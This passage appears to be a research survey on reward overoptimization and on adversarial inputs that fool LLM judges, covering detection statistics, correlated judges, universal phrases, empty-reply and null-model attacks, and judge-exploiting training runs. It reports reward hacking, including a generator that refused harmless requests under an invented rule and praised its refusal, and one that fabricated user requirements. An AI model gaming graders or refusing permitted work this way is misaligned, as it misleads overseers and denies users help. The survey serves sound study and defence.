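where $g_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th answer in that order is correct and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the probability that answer $i$ has the highest score in a random set of $n$.

Frick and colleagues plotted accuracy curves of this type for up to 32 draws on 2,555 questions with checkable answers. Reward models have no threshold for acceptance, so the team compared the chosen answer with the best one available. On a set of programming problems, many of the curves rose and then fell, which shows that overoptimization can occur without any training. But the team generally dropped questions on which fewer than 10% of the answers were correct. Convincing errors are most likely to outnumber correct answers on those questions, so the curves may understate overoptimization. Best-of-n also can't reveal errors that the generator would almost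 never make before training.

### How many wrong answers a comparison needs

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers before training, and a developer wants to notice if that rises to 20%. The developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (80% *power*). The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of wrong answers needed at each point:

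$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.1\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.8)}{(0.2-0.1)^2}\approx 196$$

The comparison takes about 200 wrong answers before training and 200 after. A generator that is right 60% of the time must answer 500 questions to supply 200 wrong answers, and one that is right 95% of the time must answer 4,000. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10% to 15%, takes about 680 wrong answers at each point. Detecting a rise from 65% to 89%, which Zhou found for one model, would take only about 45 at each point.

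The formula requires the wrong answers to be independent, and they aren't if many of them answer the same question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to one question. If a judge's wrong acceptances were equally correlated, the developer would need $1+7\times 0.53\approx 4.7$ times as many answers, or roughly 940 instead of 200. A developer who repeats the test at every checkpoint will also get false alarms much more than 5% of the time, unless they use a stricter threshold or fix the choice of checkpoints in advance.

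Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies measure both error rates on the generator's own answers at the start and end of training, and report each rate with an interval.

### Measuring without an answer key

Medical advice and summaries of research have no answer key, so a stronger judge has to stand in for one. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained generators on rubric rewards from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the generator's answers to questions from a different benchmark. The second judge costs 20 times as much, which is why it served only as the gold standard. The *proxy–gold gap* is the difference between the two average scores:

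$$D_t=\bar r_t^{\,\text{proxy}}-\bar r_t^{\,\text{gold}}$$

The size of this gap means little, because a stricter gold judge would produce a gap even if the generator had not learned to fool the training judge. Yang and colleagues therefore look for divergence, where the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, which a constant difference in strictness can't cause. They also track the *overclaim fraction*, the share of all rubric criteria that the training judge credits and the gold judge rejects.

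Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask what the generator has gained since the last checkpoint. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria that all three members of a reference panel reject. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, let $J_k$ be 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and let $w_k$ be its weight in the rubric. Then

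$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

with the sums running over all criteria of all test questions. If the training judge newly credits 50 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 20 of them, the rate is 40%. The measure needs three expensive judgments per criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues call it a lower bound on the true share of incorrect credits because a single dissenting panel member is enough to excuse a credit. That holds only if the panel's unanimous rejections are themselves correct.

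The exploitation rate can also rise when exploitation doesn't. Suppose the answers fail 1,000 criteria, and the training judge wrongly credits a new random 5% of them at each checkpoint. About 48 of those credits are new each time. If the generator also learns to meet 100 criteria between two early checkpoints, the exploitation rate is 32%. If it learns to meet only 10 between two later ones, the rate is 83%, even though the judge is no worse and the generator has found no weakness in it. The overclaim fraction would stay roughly constant, so reporting both is useful.

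Mahmoud and colleagues' other measure, the *self-internalization gap*, needs no judge at all. The developer puts the rubric in the generator's instructions and samples answers $o$ to each question. The generator's own probabilities then show how likely those answers would have been without the rubric. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(o)-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}(o)\right]$$

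$\Delta$ is normally negative. A value of −0.1 means that each token is on average about 10% less probable without the rubric. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the generator's output without the rubric becomes more like its output with it.

In each of four training runs, $\Delta$ and the reference panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, which makes $\Delta$ a promising signal for when to stop training. Their correlation was also at least 0.91 in every run, but this is weaker evidence because two curves that both rise through most of training will correlate. $\Delta$ can't reveal a flaw in the rubric itself. With the stronger training judge, $\Delta$ kept improving until the end of training, but judges who graded without the rubric preferred the generator from before training.

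### When the gold standard makes the same mistakes

All the measures that rely on a stronger judge share a weakness. If the gold judge accepts a share $g$ of the answers, then

$$p-g=(p-a)-(g-a)$$

The measured gap is the training judge's true gap minus the gold judge's own. Any error that both judges make cancels out.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, the number of wrong answers that the training judge accepts rises from 8 to 28. Suppose the gold judge accepts all 60 correct answers and half of the wrong answers that the training judge accepts. The score it gives rises from 64 to 74, although the generator has not improved. The measured gap grows by 10 points, while the true gap grows by 20. Yang and colleagues' test would not detect a divergence, because both scores went up. They acknowledge that their test can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the generator.

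Using several gold judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine language models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators set the correct answer. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth

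$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

The majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

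Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. This is unlikely to explain most of the result, because the simulation of independent judges accounted for the items' difficulty, and the nine judges were worth only 2.0 independent judges on pairs of answers from RewardBench.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar but milder problem. Its ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when they all agreed. When every vote counted as separate evidence, a difference between two sets of answers was statistically significant in 79% of resampled tests, compared with 52% when each pair of answers counted once. Judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Switching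 to another model therefore removed only about a third of the correlation.

Both studies used fixed test items. Zhou measured how much the errors of judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families overlapped on answers from a generator that had already trained on its own verdicts. The correlations between the judges' acceptances of wrong answers ranged from 0.29 to 0.38, which makes the three judges equivalent to 1.7 to 1.9 independent ones. All three accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent.

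Comparing a judge's scores with those of human graders partially checks its reliability. The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with human graders, about as high as human graders score with one another. But the comparison has to include answers from late in training, because agreement on earlier answers is only another score on a fixed set of outputs.

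## Studies that search for inputs a fixed judge gets wrong

An *adversarial example* is an input built or altered to make a trained system give the wrong output. For a judge, it is a text that gets a better verdict than its content deserves. Some adversarial examples are *universal*: the same string works on almost any question. A generator that learned such a string could get good verdicts without answering the questions.

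Researchers have found inputs that a fixed judge gets wrong by searching on a substitute model, by searching among strings that a judge model would be likely to write, and by accident, when a training run went wrong. A successful search proves that the judge has a flaw, but not that a generator would find the flaw in training or that a person would make the same mistake.

### Short phrases that raise any score

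Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, assumed that an attacker cannot see inside the judge. They therefore searched on a small open model, FlanT5-xl, and then tried the results on other judges. The search builds a phrase one word at a time. It appends every word from an English word list to a few dozen texts, keeps the word that raises the average score most, and repeats:

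$$\delta_{l+1}=\arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[s(x+\delta_{1:l}+\delta)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score, $x$ is a text, and $\delta_{1:l}$ are the words chosen so far.

Adding four words raised FlanT5-xl's average rating of machine-written summaries from 3.7 to 4.7 out of 5, and its average rating of dialogue replies from 2.9 to 4.6. The attack was much weaker when the judge had to choose between two texts, raising the average probability of choosing the altered text from 50% to between 51% and 57%. A phrase that works in comparisons is probably harder to find because it has to work whatever the other text is.

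The phrases also raised ratings from Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. All of these judges were very vulnerable when rating how well a reply continued a conversation, but results on summaries were mixed. Some of the judges were poor even without the phrases. Mistral-7B's overall ratings of the summaries had a correlation of only 0.10 with human ratings, compared with 0.53 for GPT-3.5.

Raina and colleagues also tried to detect the altered texts by their *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The best detectors had F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.70 to 0.74 on summaries and up to 0.82 on dialogues. Half of the test texts were altered, so flagging every text would have scored 0.67, only slightly below the best detectors' scores on summaries.

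### A constant reply that outscored real systems

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues attacked public leaderboards with "null models", programs that return the same text for every instruction. One of the leaderboards, AlpacaEval 2.0, uses GPT-4 to compare a model's replies to 805 instructions with a reference model's.

Their first null models returned persuasive replies, such as claims that the response met every grading criterion, but GPT-4 preferred these less than 1% of the time. A judge model receives the grading form, the instruction and both replies as one continuous text. The reply that worked imitated parts of the form, which confused GPT-4 about which text it was supposed to compare. It achieved a win rate of 76.8% after the benchmark's correction for length.

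The team then added a prefix found by random search, which makes small changes and keeps those that make GPT-4 more likely to choose the null model. The search used ten instructions from a public dataset and none from the benchmark. The win rate rose to 86.5%, while the best verified real system on the leaderboard had 57.5%. The same method outscored the best verified system slightly on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, and clearly on a third, MT-Bench.

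This is a serious flaw in a leaderboard, but it has little to do with telling right answers from wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues assume that people would never prefer such a reply. They did not test this, but it is surely right. A generator in training is also unlikely to produce a long imitation of a form it has never seen. The failure of the persuasive replies is more relevant to convincing wrong answers, because it shows that GPT-4 did not automatically accept claims in a reply about its quality. But those replies contained no attempt at the task, so the test doesn't show how GPT-4 would treat a confident answer with a mistake in it.

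### A failed training run that exposed a flaw

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much simpler attack that they found by accident. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge had a reference answer to every question and only had to decide whether the 7B model's answer matched it.

During training, the generator's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The team then gave the trained generator 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, it wrote only a two-word heading to introduce its reasoning. Nearly all of its other outputs were single sentences saying it would work through the problem. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs as correct, so the generator earned an average reward of about 0.9 without solving any of the problems.

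Zhao and colleagues then tested ten replies without content on about 18,000 questions from five datasets. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the other six were common openings to a solution, including one heading in four languages. The table compares the results with each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary answers with human-checked labels.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Average false-positive rate on empty replies | Highest rate for one reply on one dataset |
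|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers barely predicts how often it accepts empty replies. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are equally accurate on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts empty replies more than four times as often.

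The averages also understate the risk, because a generator needs only one reply that works. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, has an average rate below 10% but accepted one of the headings on 87% of competition mathematics problems. Rates also vary with the type of question, and the effect differs between judges. OpenAI's o1 accepted an average of 17.6% of empty replies to grade-school arithmetic problems and 0.4% of those to competition problems, while the averages for Claude 4 Sonnet were 4.7% and 28.2%.

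### Why larger judges were not reliably safer

Larger Qwen2.5 models did not consistently have lower false-positive rates. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, but its verdicts barely agreed with people's, so it was useless as a judge. Rates rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves, find that their own solution matches the reference answer, and report a match without properly looking at the generator's reply. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the reply and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 88% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on MATH, a dataset of high-school competition problems. These drops support the explanation, although removing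 the question also changes the task in other ways. On open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and a judge often needs to see those questions to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. The combination lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. On grade-school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 13% to 88%. If solving the question causes the error, the instruction to reason may have led the smaller model to make it too. The Llama judges mostly improved, however, so the effect depends on the model.

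New phrases were easy to find. The team searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to three of the known phrases and tried six of the closest matches on GPT-4o. On grade-school arithmetic, GPT-4o accepted them 26% of the time on average. A filter that blocks a fixed list of phrases would therefore miss many others.

### The retrained judge

To fix the flaw, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The resulting judge accepted 0.1% of the empty replies on average and 2.9% in the worst case, even though none of the ten test replies appeared in its training data. Its accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.5%, about the same as GPT-4o's.

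However, most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B did not depend on the added fragments. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, already had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the original. Both fine-tuned judges also used a different prompt from the original, which may account for part of the drop. The fragments mainly helped with the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Gupta and Joshi point out that they tested the new judge only offline, so a generator trained against it might still find some other weakness.

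### Searching among strings a model would write

A search over the whole vocabulary can find strings that no generator would produce. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) therefore restricts its search to strings to which the judge model assigns high probability. It gives the model a question and the cue that normally precedes a solution. The search starts with the 300 most probable next tokens, extends them, keeps the 200 most probable two-token strings, and continues in this way up to seven tokens.

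The team then submitted each string to the judge as a complete answer. A judge of this type gives its verdict in one word, so the decision depends on the scores, or *logits*, that the model assigns to the two possible words:

$$F=z_{\text{No}}-z_{\text{Yes}}$$

The judge accepts if $F$ is negative. The search keeps every string that turns a rejection into an acceptance. These strings have perplexities of about 1 to 100, while gradient-based attacks typically produce strings with perplexities in the millions.

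Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 judge-dataset pairs, at least one discovered string worked on more than 90% of the questions. Averaged over the six judges, at least one of Zhao and colleagues' ten replies worked on 97% of the questions in the grade-school arithmetic dataset and on 54% to 72% in the other three.

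The comparison favours the search, because it counts a success if any string in a large pool works. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, 99.9% of the questions had at least one string that worked, out of a pool of 936. The string that had worked most widely during the search succeeded on only 33% of the questions, and the top ten together on 62%. Zhao and colleagues' ten replies did slightly better, at 68%. A generator would have to settle on one or a few strings, so the rates for single strings are a better guide to what it could gain.

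Some of the strings contained markup that chat software uses to separate speakers, which a developer can filter out. When Li and colleagues removed all strings with such markup or other telltale features, the rate for Omni-Judge, a judge specialized in mathematics, fell from 30% to 1%, but the rate for Qwen3-30B fell only from 98% to 95%. A single everyday word of agreement made Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

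### Strings attached to wrong answers

All these rates are for strings that replace the answer. In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues took the correct answer to a different question, presented it as the solution in a sentence, and added a discovered string at the end. At least one string worked on 58% of the questions for Omni-Judge and 28% for Llama-3.2-3B. The figure was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

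Even these answers are not very convincing, because they contain no reasoning and give the final result of another problem. A person with the reference answer would reject them at once. The lower rates suggest that adding a clearly wrong result often makes the judge reject an answer it would otherwise have accepted.

Searches against software tests come closer to producing convincing wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs for models to fix. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker that could revise its attempts found an incorrect fix that passed the tests. These fixes were actual programs, and a reader might have to understand the code to see what was wrong.

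### What happened when generators trained against these judges

Li and colleagues also tested whether a generator would find such flaws without help. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 500 MATH problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge, in ten runs with different random seeds. Five of these runs collapsed, as did three of ten runs on grade-school arithmetic. Across all 20 runs, 88% of the wrong answers that the judge accepted were empty.

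Li and colleagues say a run has collapsed once the judge has accepted 200 wrong answers out of the 8,000 the generator writes, so the term covers a wide range of outcomes. In two of the three collapsed arithmetic runs, about 80% of the accepted answers were still correct. In the third, the judge accepted 5,629 wrong answers, and the generator ended up writing nothing. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance seems to have played a large part in whether the generator found the flaw.

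A stronger generator, Qwen2.5-7B, exploited the judge less. In three runs, the judge accepted between 96 and 191 wrong answers, too few to count as collapse. This generator solved more of the problems, so it probably had less to gain from empty answers. After the team fine-tuned the judge to reject the discovered strings, none of the small generator's runs collapsed.

The search results were a poor guide to which judges would fail in training:

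| Judge | MATH questions on which at least one searched string worked | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | 99% | No collapse |
| General-Verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 collapsed |

Omni-Judge remained reliable because the small generator never produced the strings that fool it. Searches on other models had found those strings, and a string that is probable under one model may be very improbable under another.

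When an answer broke off before reaching a result, General-Verifier sometimes supplied a result in its own reasoning and then approved the answer, a failure that the search had not covered. This resembles the explanation that Zhao and colleagues propose for large judges. About half of the generator's outputs in these runs were wrong answers that the judge accepted.

The two studies' results for fixed inputs also differ. Zhao and colleagues found that Omni-Judge accepted their ten replies 14% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst case. When Li and colleagues tried the same replies on Omni-Judge, none worked on more than 0.4% of the questions in any dataset. Different prompts or ways of reading the verdict could explain this. If so, a judge's vulnerability depends on the whole grading setup, and a developer can't rely on a published rate for the model alone.

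Other studies differ on how well attacks on a judge predict what happens when a generator is trained against it. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge of individual reasoning steps that resisted gradient attacks but that a generator still learned to exploit. In another study from their survey, attacks and training gave matching results. Simple patterns fooled judges that write out a verdict but not judges that output only a score, and a generator exploited a judge that writes out a verdict but not one that outputs only a score.

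### Newer judges

The newest proprietary judge in these experiments is a May 2025 version of Claude 4 Sonnet, so the rates for it, GPT-4o and o1 may not hold for proprietary models available in late 2026. Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, still uses Zhao and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o and o1.

Newer open models have not been consistently harder to fool. Qwen3-30B accepted at least one of Zhao and colleagues' ten replies on 79% to 98% of the questions, depending on the dataset, compared with 14% to 93% for the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.3-70B appears to have improved on competition problems, where it accepted at least one of the ten replies on 33% of the questions. Llama-3-70B had accepted a single reply on 95% of them, though the two teams' setups may differ. On grade-school arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B still accepted at least one of the ten replies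 on 99% of the questions.

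## Training experiments scored by a stronger judge

When there is no answer key, researchers can study overoptimization by treating a strong judge's scores as the truth. This judge, called the gold judge, grades a large set of answers, and the researchers train weaker judges to reproduce its grades. They then train a generator to get high scores from one of the weaker judges, while the gold judge scores samples of its answers. The weaker judge stands in for an ordinary reward model, and the gold judge stands in for the people whose preferences a reward model is supposed to learn.

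An experiment like this treats the gold judge's scores as correct by definition. This is harmless when measuring how well an imitation of that judge holds up under optimization pressure, but it becomes a problem when the generator learns to fool the gold judge too.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues introduced this design at OpenAI in 2022. Their gold judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the generator, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, against each smaller reward model using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

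With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, and let $R$ be the gain in gold score. Two simple formulas fit the averages well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how much early optimization helps, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the benefit declines. Both depend on the reward model and the method, so each of the two formulas has its own coefficients.

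For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on $n$, provided that no two answers tie. An answer that outscores a share $u$ of the generator's answers is $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely to come out of best-of-n as out of a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers. The average of $\log u$ over those answers is $-1/n$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n+(n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

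For $n=64$, this is $4.159-0.984\approx 3.17$ nats, which gives $d\approx 1.78$.

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak lies at

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, which gives

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

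It is much easier to overshoot the peak by training too long than by sampling too much, although the two curves return to zero at similar multiples of the peak distance. The best-of-n curve does so at twice that distance, and the reinforcement-learning curve at $e\approx 2.7$ times. If the gold score peaked at best-of-64, best-of-1,000 would still keep 87% of the maximum gain, and losing all of it would take about 890,000 samples. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would therefore lose its entire gain by about step 2,700.

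Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they could only check that a curve fitted to the early part of a run also matched the later part. The reinforcement learning formula must fail near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning also needs far more KL divergence than the other method to achieve the same gain, so 10 nats may be well short of the peak for reinforcement learning but far past it for the other method. The curves for the two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

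The pattern is much noisier on individual questions. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the reward model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which the gold judge scored far lower. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold judge scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge's 0.48. So even in the original experiment, the gold judge could score a wrong answer above a correct one.

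### What moved the peak and what didn't

Larger reward models produced higher peak gold scores. In the reinforcement-learning runs, $\alpha$ was about the same for every size and $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a small reduction in it can raise the peak a lot. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the gold score would peak at 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.36. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 would move the peak to 20 nats and raise the gain to 1.79.

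More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but going through the same comparisons four times did not.

The size of the generator mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter generator started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend.

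A KL penalty didn't help either, except as a form of early stopping, because it made the generator converge sooner. At any given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without one but no higher gold score. The team warns that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

The formula also suggests a benefit from replacing the reward model during training. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model trained on fresh labels. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain is

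$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

The last term is the benefit of the fresh reward models. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and it must fail when the stages become very short.

### The same decline without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, that differ in their loss functions. For each method they tried seven settings of the parameter that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. GPT-4, the gold-standard judge, compared each summary with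 one from the dataset.

Win rates peaked at a moderate KL divergence and then fell. Under the loosest settings, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in $d$, the best-of-n shape, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the data do not show which of the 2022 formulas is better.

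The smallest model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest showed little or none when trained with IPO. This need not contradict the 2022 result, because in DPO the generator is also the implicit reward model, so a larger generator means a larger reward model.

The study is less controlled than the original because people, not GPT-4, chose the preferred summaries in the training data. Part of the decline could therefore come from differences between their judgments and GPT-4's. Rafailov and colleagues also tried to correct for the models' tendency to write longer summaries. The correction changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, so the models were not exploiting length alone.

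### Judges that scored alike but trained very different generators

The reward models in the 2022 study returned only a number. A *reasoning judge* writes an analysis of the answer before giving its verdict, which tends to make it more accurate on fixed tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reasoning judges are also better to train against.

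Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9, and the team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to copy the gold judge's written analyses. The team then trained the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. Finally, the team trained three small generators, including Llama-3.1-8B, against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

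On a fixed set of 738 answers, the 14B non-reasoning judge and the 8B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge about equally well, scoring 87.8 and 89.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. But every generator trained against a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their gold scores fell. Larger non-reasoning judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, much as in the 2022 study, but none prevented it. The generator also exploited the 14B judge at all four KL penalty strengths the team tried.

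The gold score kept rising during training against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly, to near the top of the scale. The team read the answers to find out why.

One of these generators, trained from Llama-3.1-8B against the 4B reasoning judge, learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add text praising the refusal as correct. The team found this strategy in all 100 of the outputs they examined. The gold judge gave these outputs good scores, even though its instructions told it to give very poor scores to answers written to manipulate the judge. The team rewrote those instructions several times to target the strategy, but this did not help.

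The strategy also worked on a different judge. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's replies with those of a reference model. On its 250 creative-writing prompts, the generator scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's harder, more technical prompts, it scored 39.1%. The other two generators scored lower on this benchmark.

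A second version of the experiment used judges that compare two answers. The generator trained against the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. The generator made up requirements that its own reply met and added them to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine.

GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that other companies' models don't have. Liu and colleagues could have tested this with Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge, but they preferred GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce.

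Several further runs show that agreement with the gold judge did not decide the outcome:

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Result under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, never saw the gold judge's analyses | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, copied short analyses | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
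| 8B, reasoning, copied medium-length analyses | 86.0 | Better, but below the last two on average |
| 4B, reasoning, copied long analyses | 85.9 | Very high scores |
| 8B, reasoning, copied long analyses | 89.3 | Very high scores |

Three of these judges have an agreement of about 86, but the generators trained against them had quite different results. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. That may hold for judges built in the same way, but it clearly doesn't hold for these three.

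The best results came from judges that had copied the gold judge's long analyses. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that it is valuable to supervise a judge's reasoning in detail. But the generators may also have scored well by exploiting weaknesses that these judges shared with the gold judge. Exploiting a weakness that only the imitation has lowers a generator's gold score. A close imitation has fewer such weaknesses than a poor one, so whatever the generator finds is likely to work on the gold judge too. The 1.7B reasoning judge fits this explanation. It was apparently too small to imitate the gold judge closely, and its generators' gold scores fell again, although less than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

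The run with the rising gold score produced a chatbot that refused to write an essay on good habits, which made it useless to users despite its score. Nobody would mistake such a refusal for a good answer, so this is an extreme case of degenerate output, not a convincing wrong answer.

### Rubric rewards and credit for incomplete answers

Mahmoud and colleagues studied errors that are harder to see. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with rubric rewards. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong training judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields.

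With the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medical questions and between 19% and 28% for scientific ones, with no upward trend. For larger generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share on medical questions with the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

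This share can rise just because a generator makes fewer genuine gains late in training. But the medical run with the weak judge also got worse on the clinical conversations in HealthBench. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of training.

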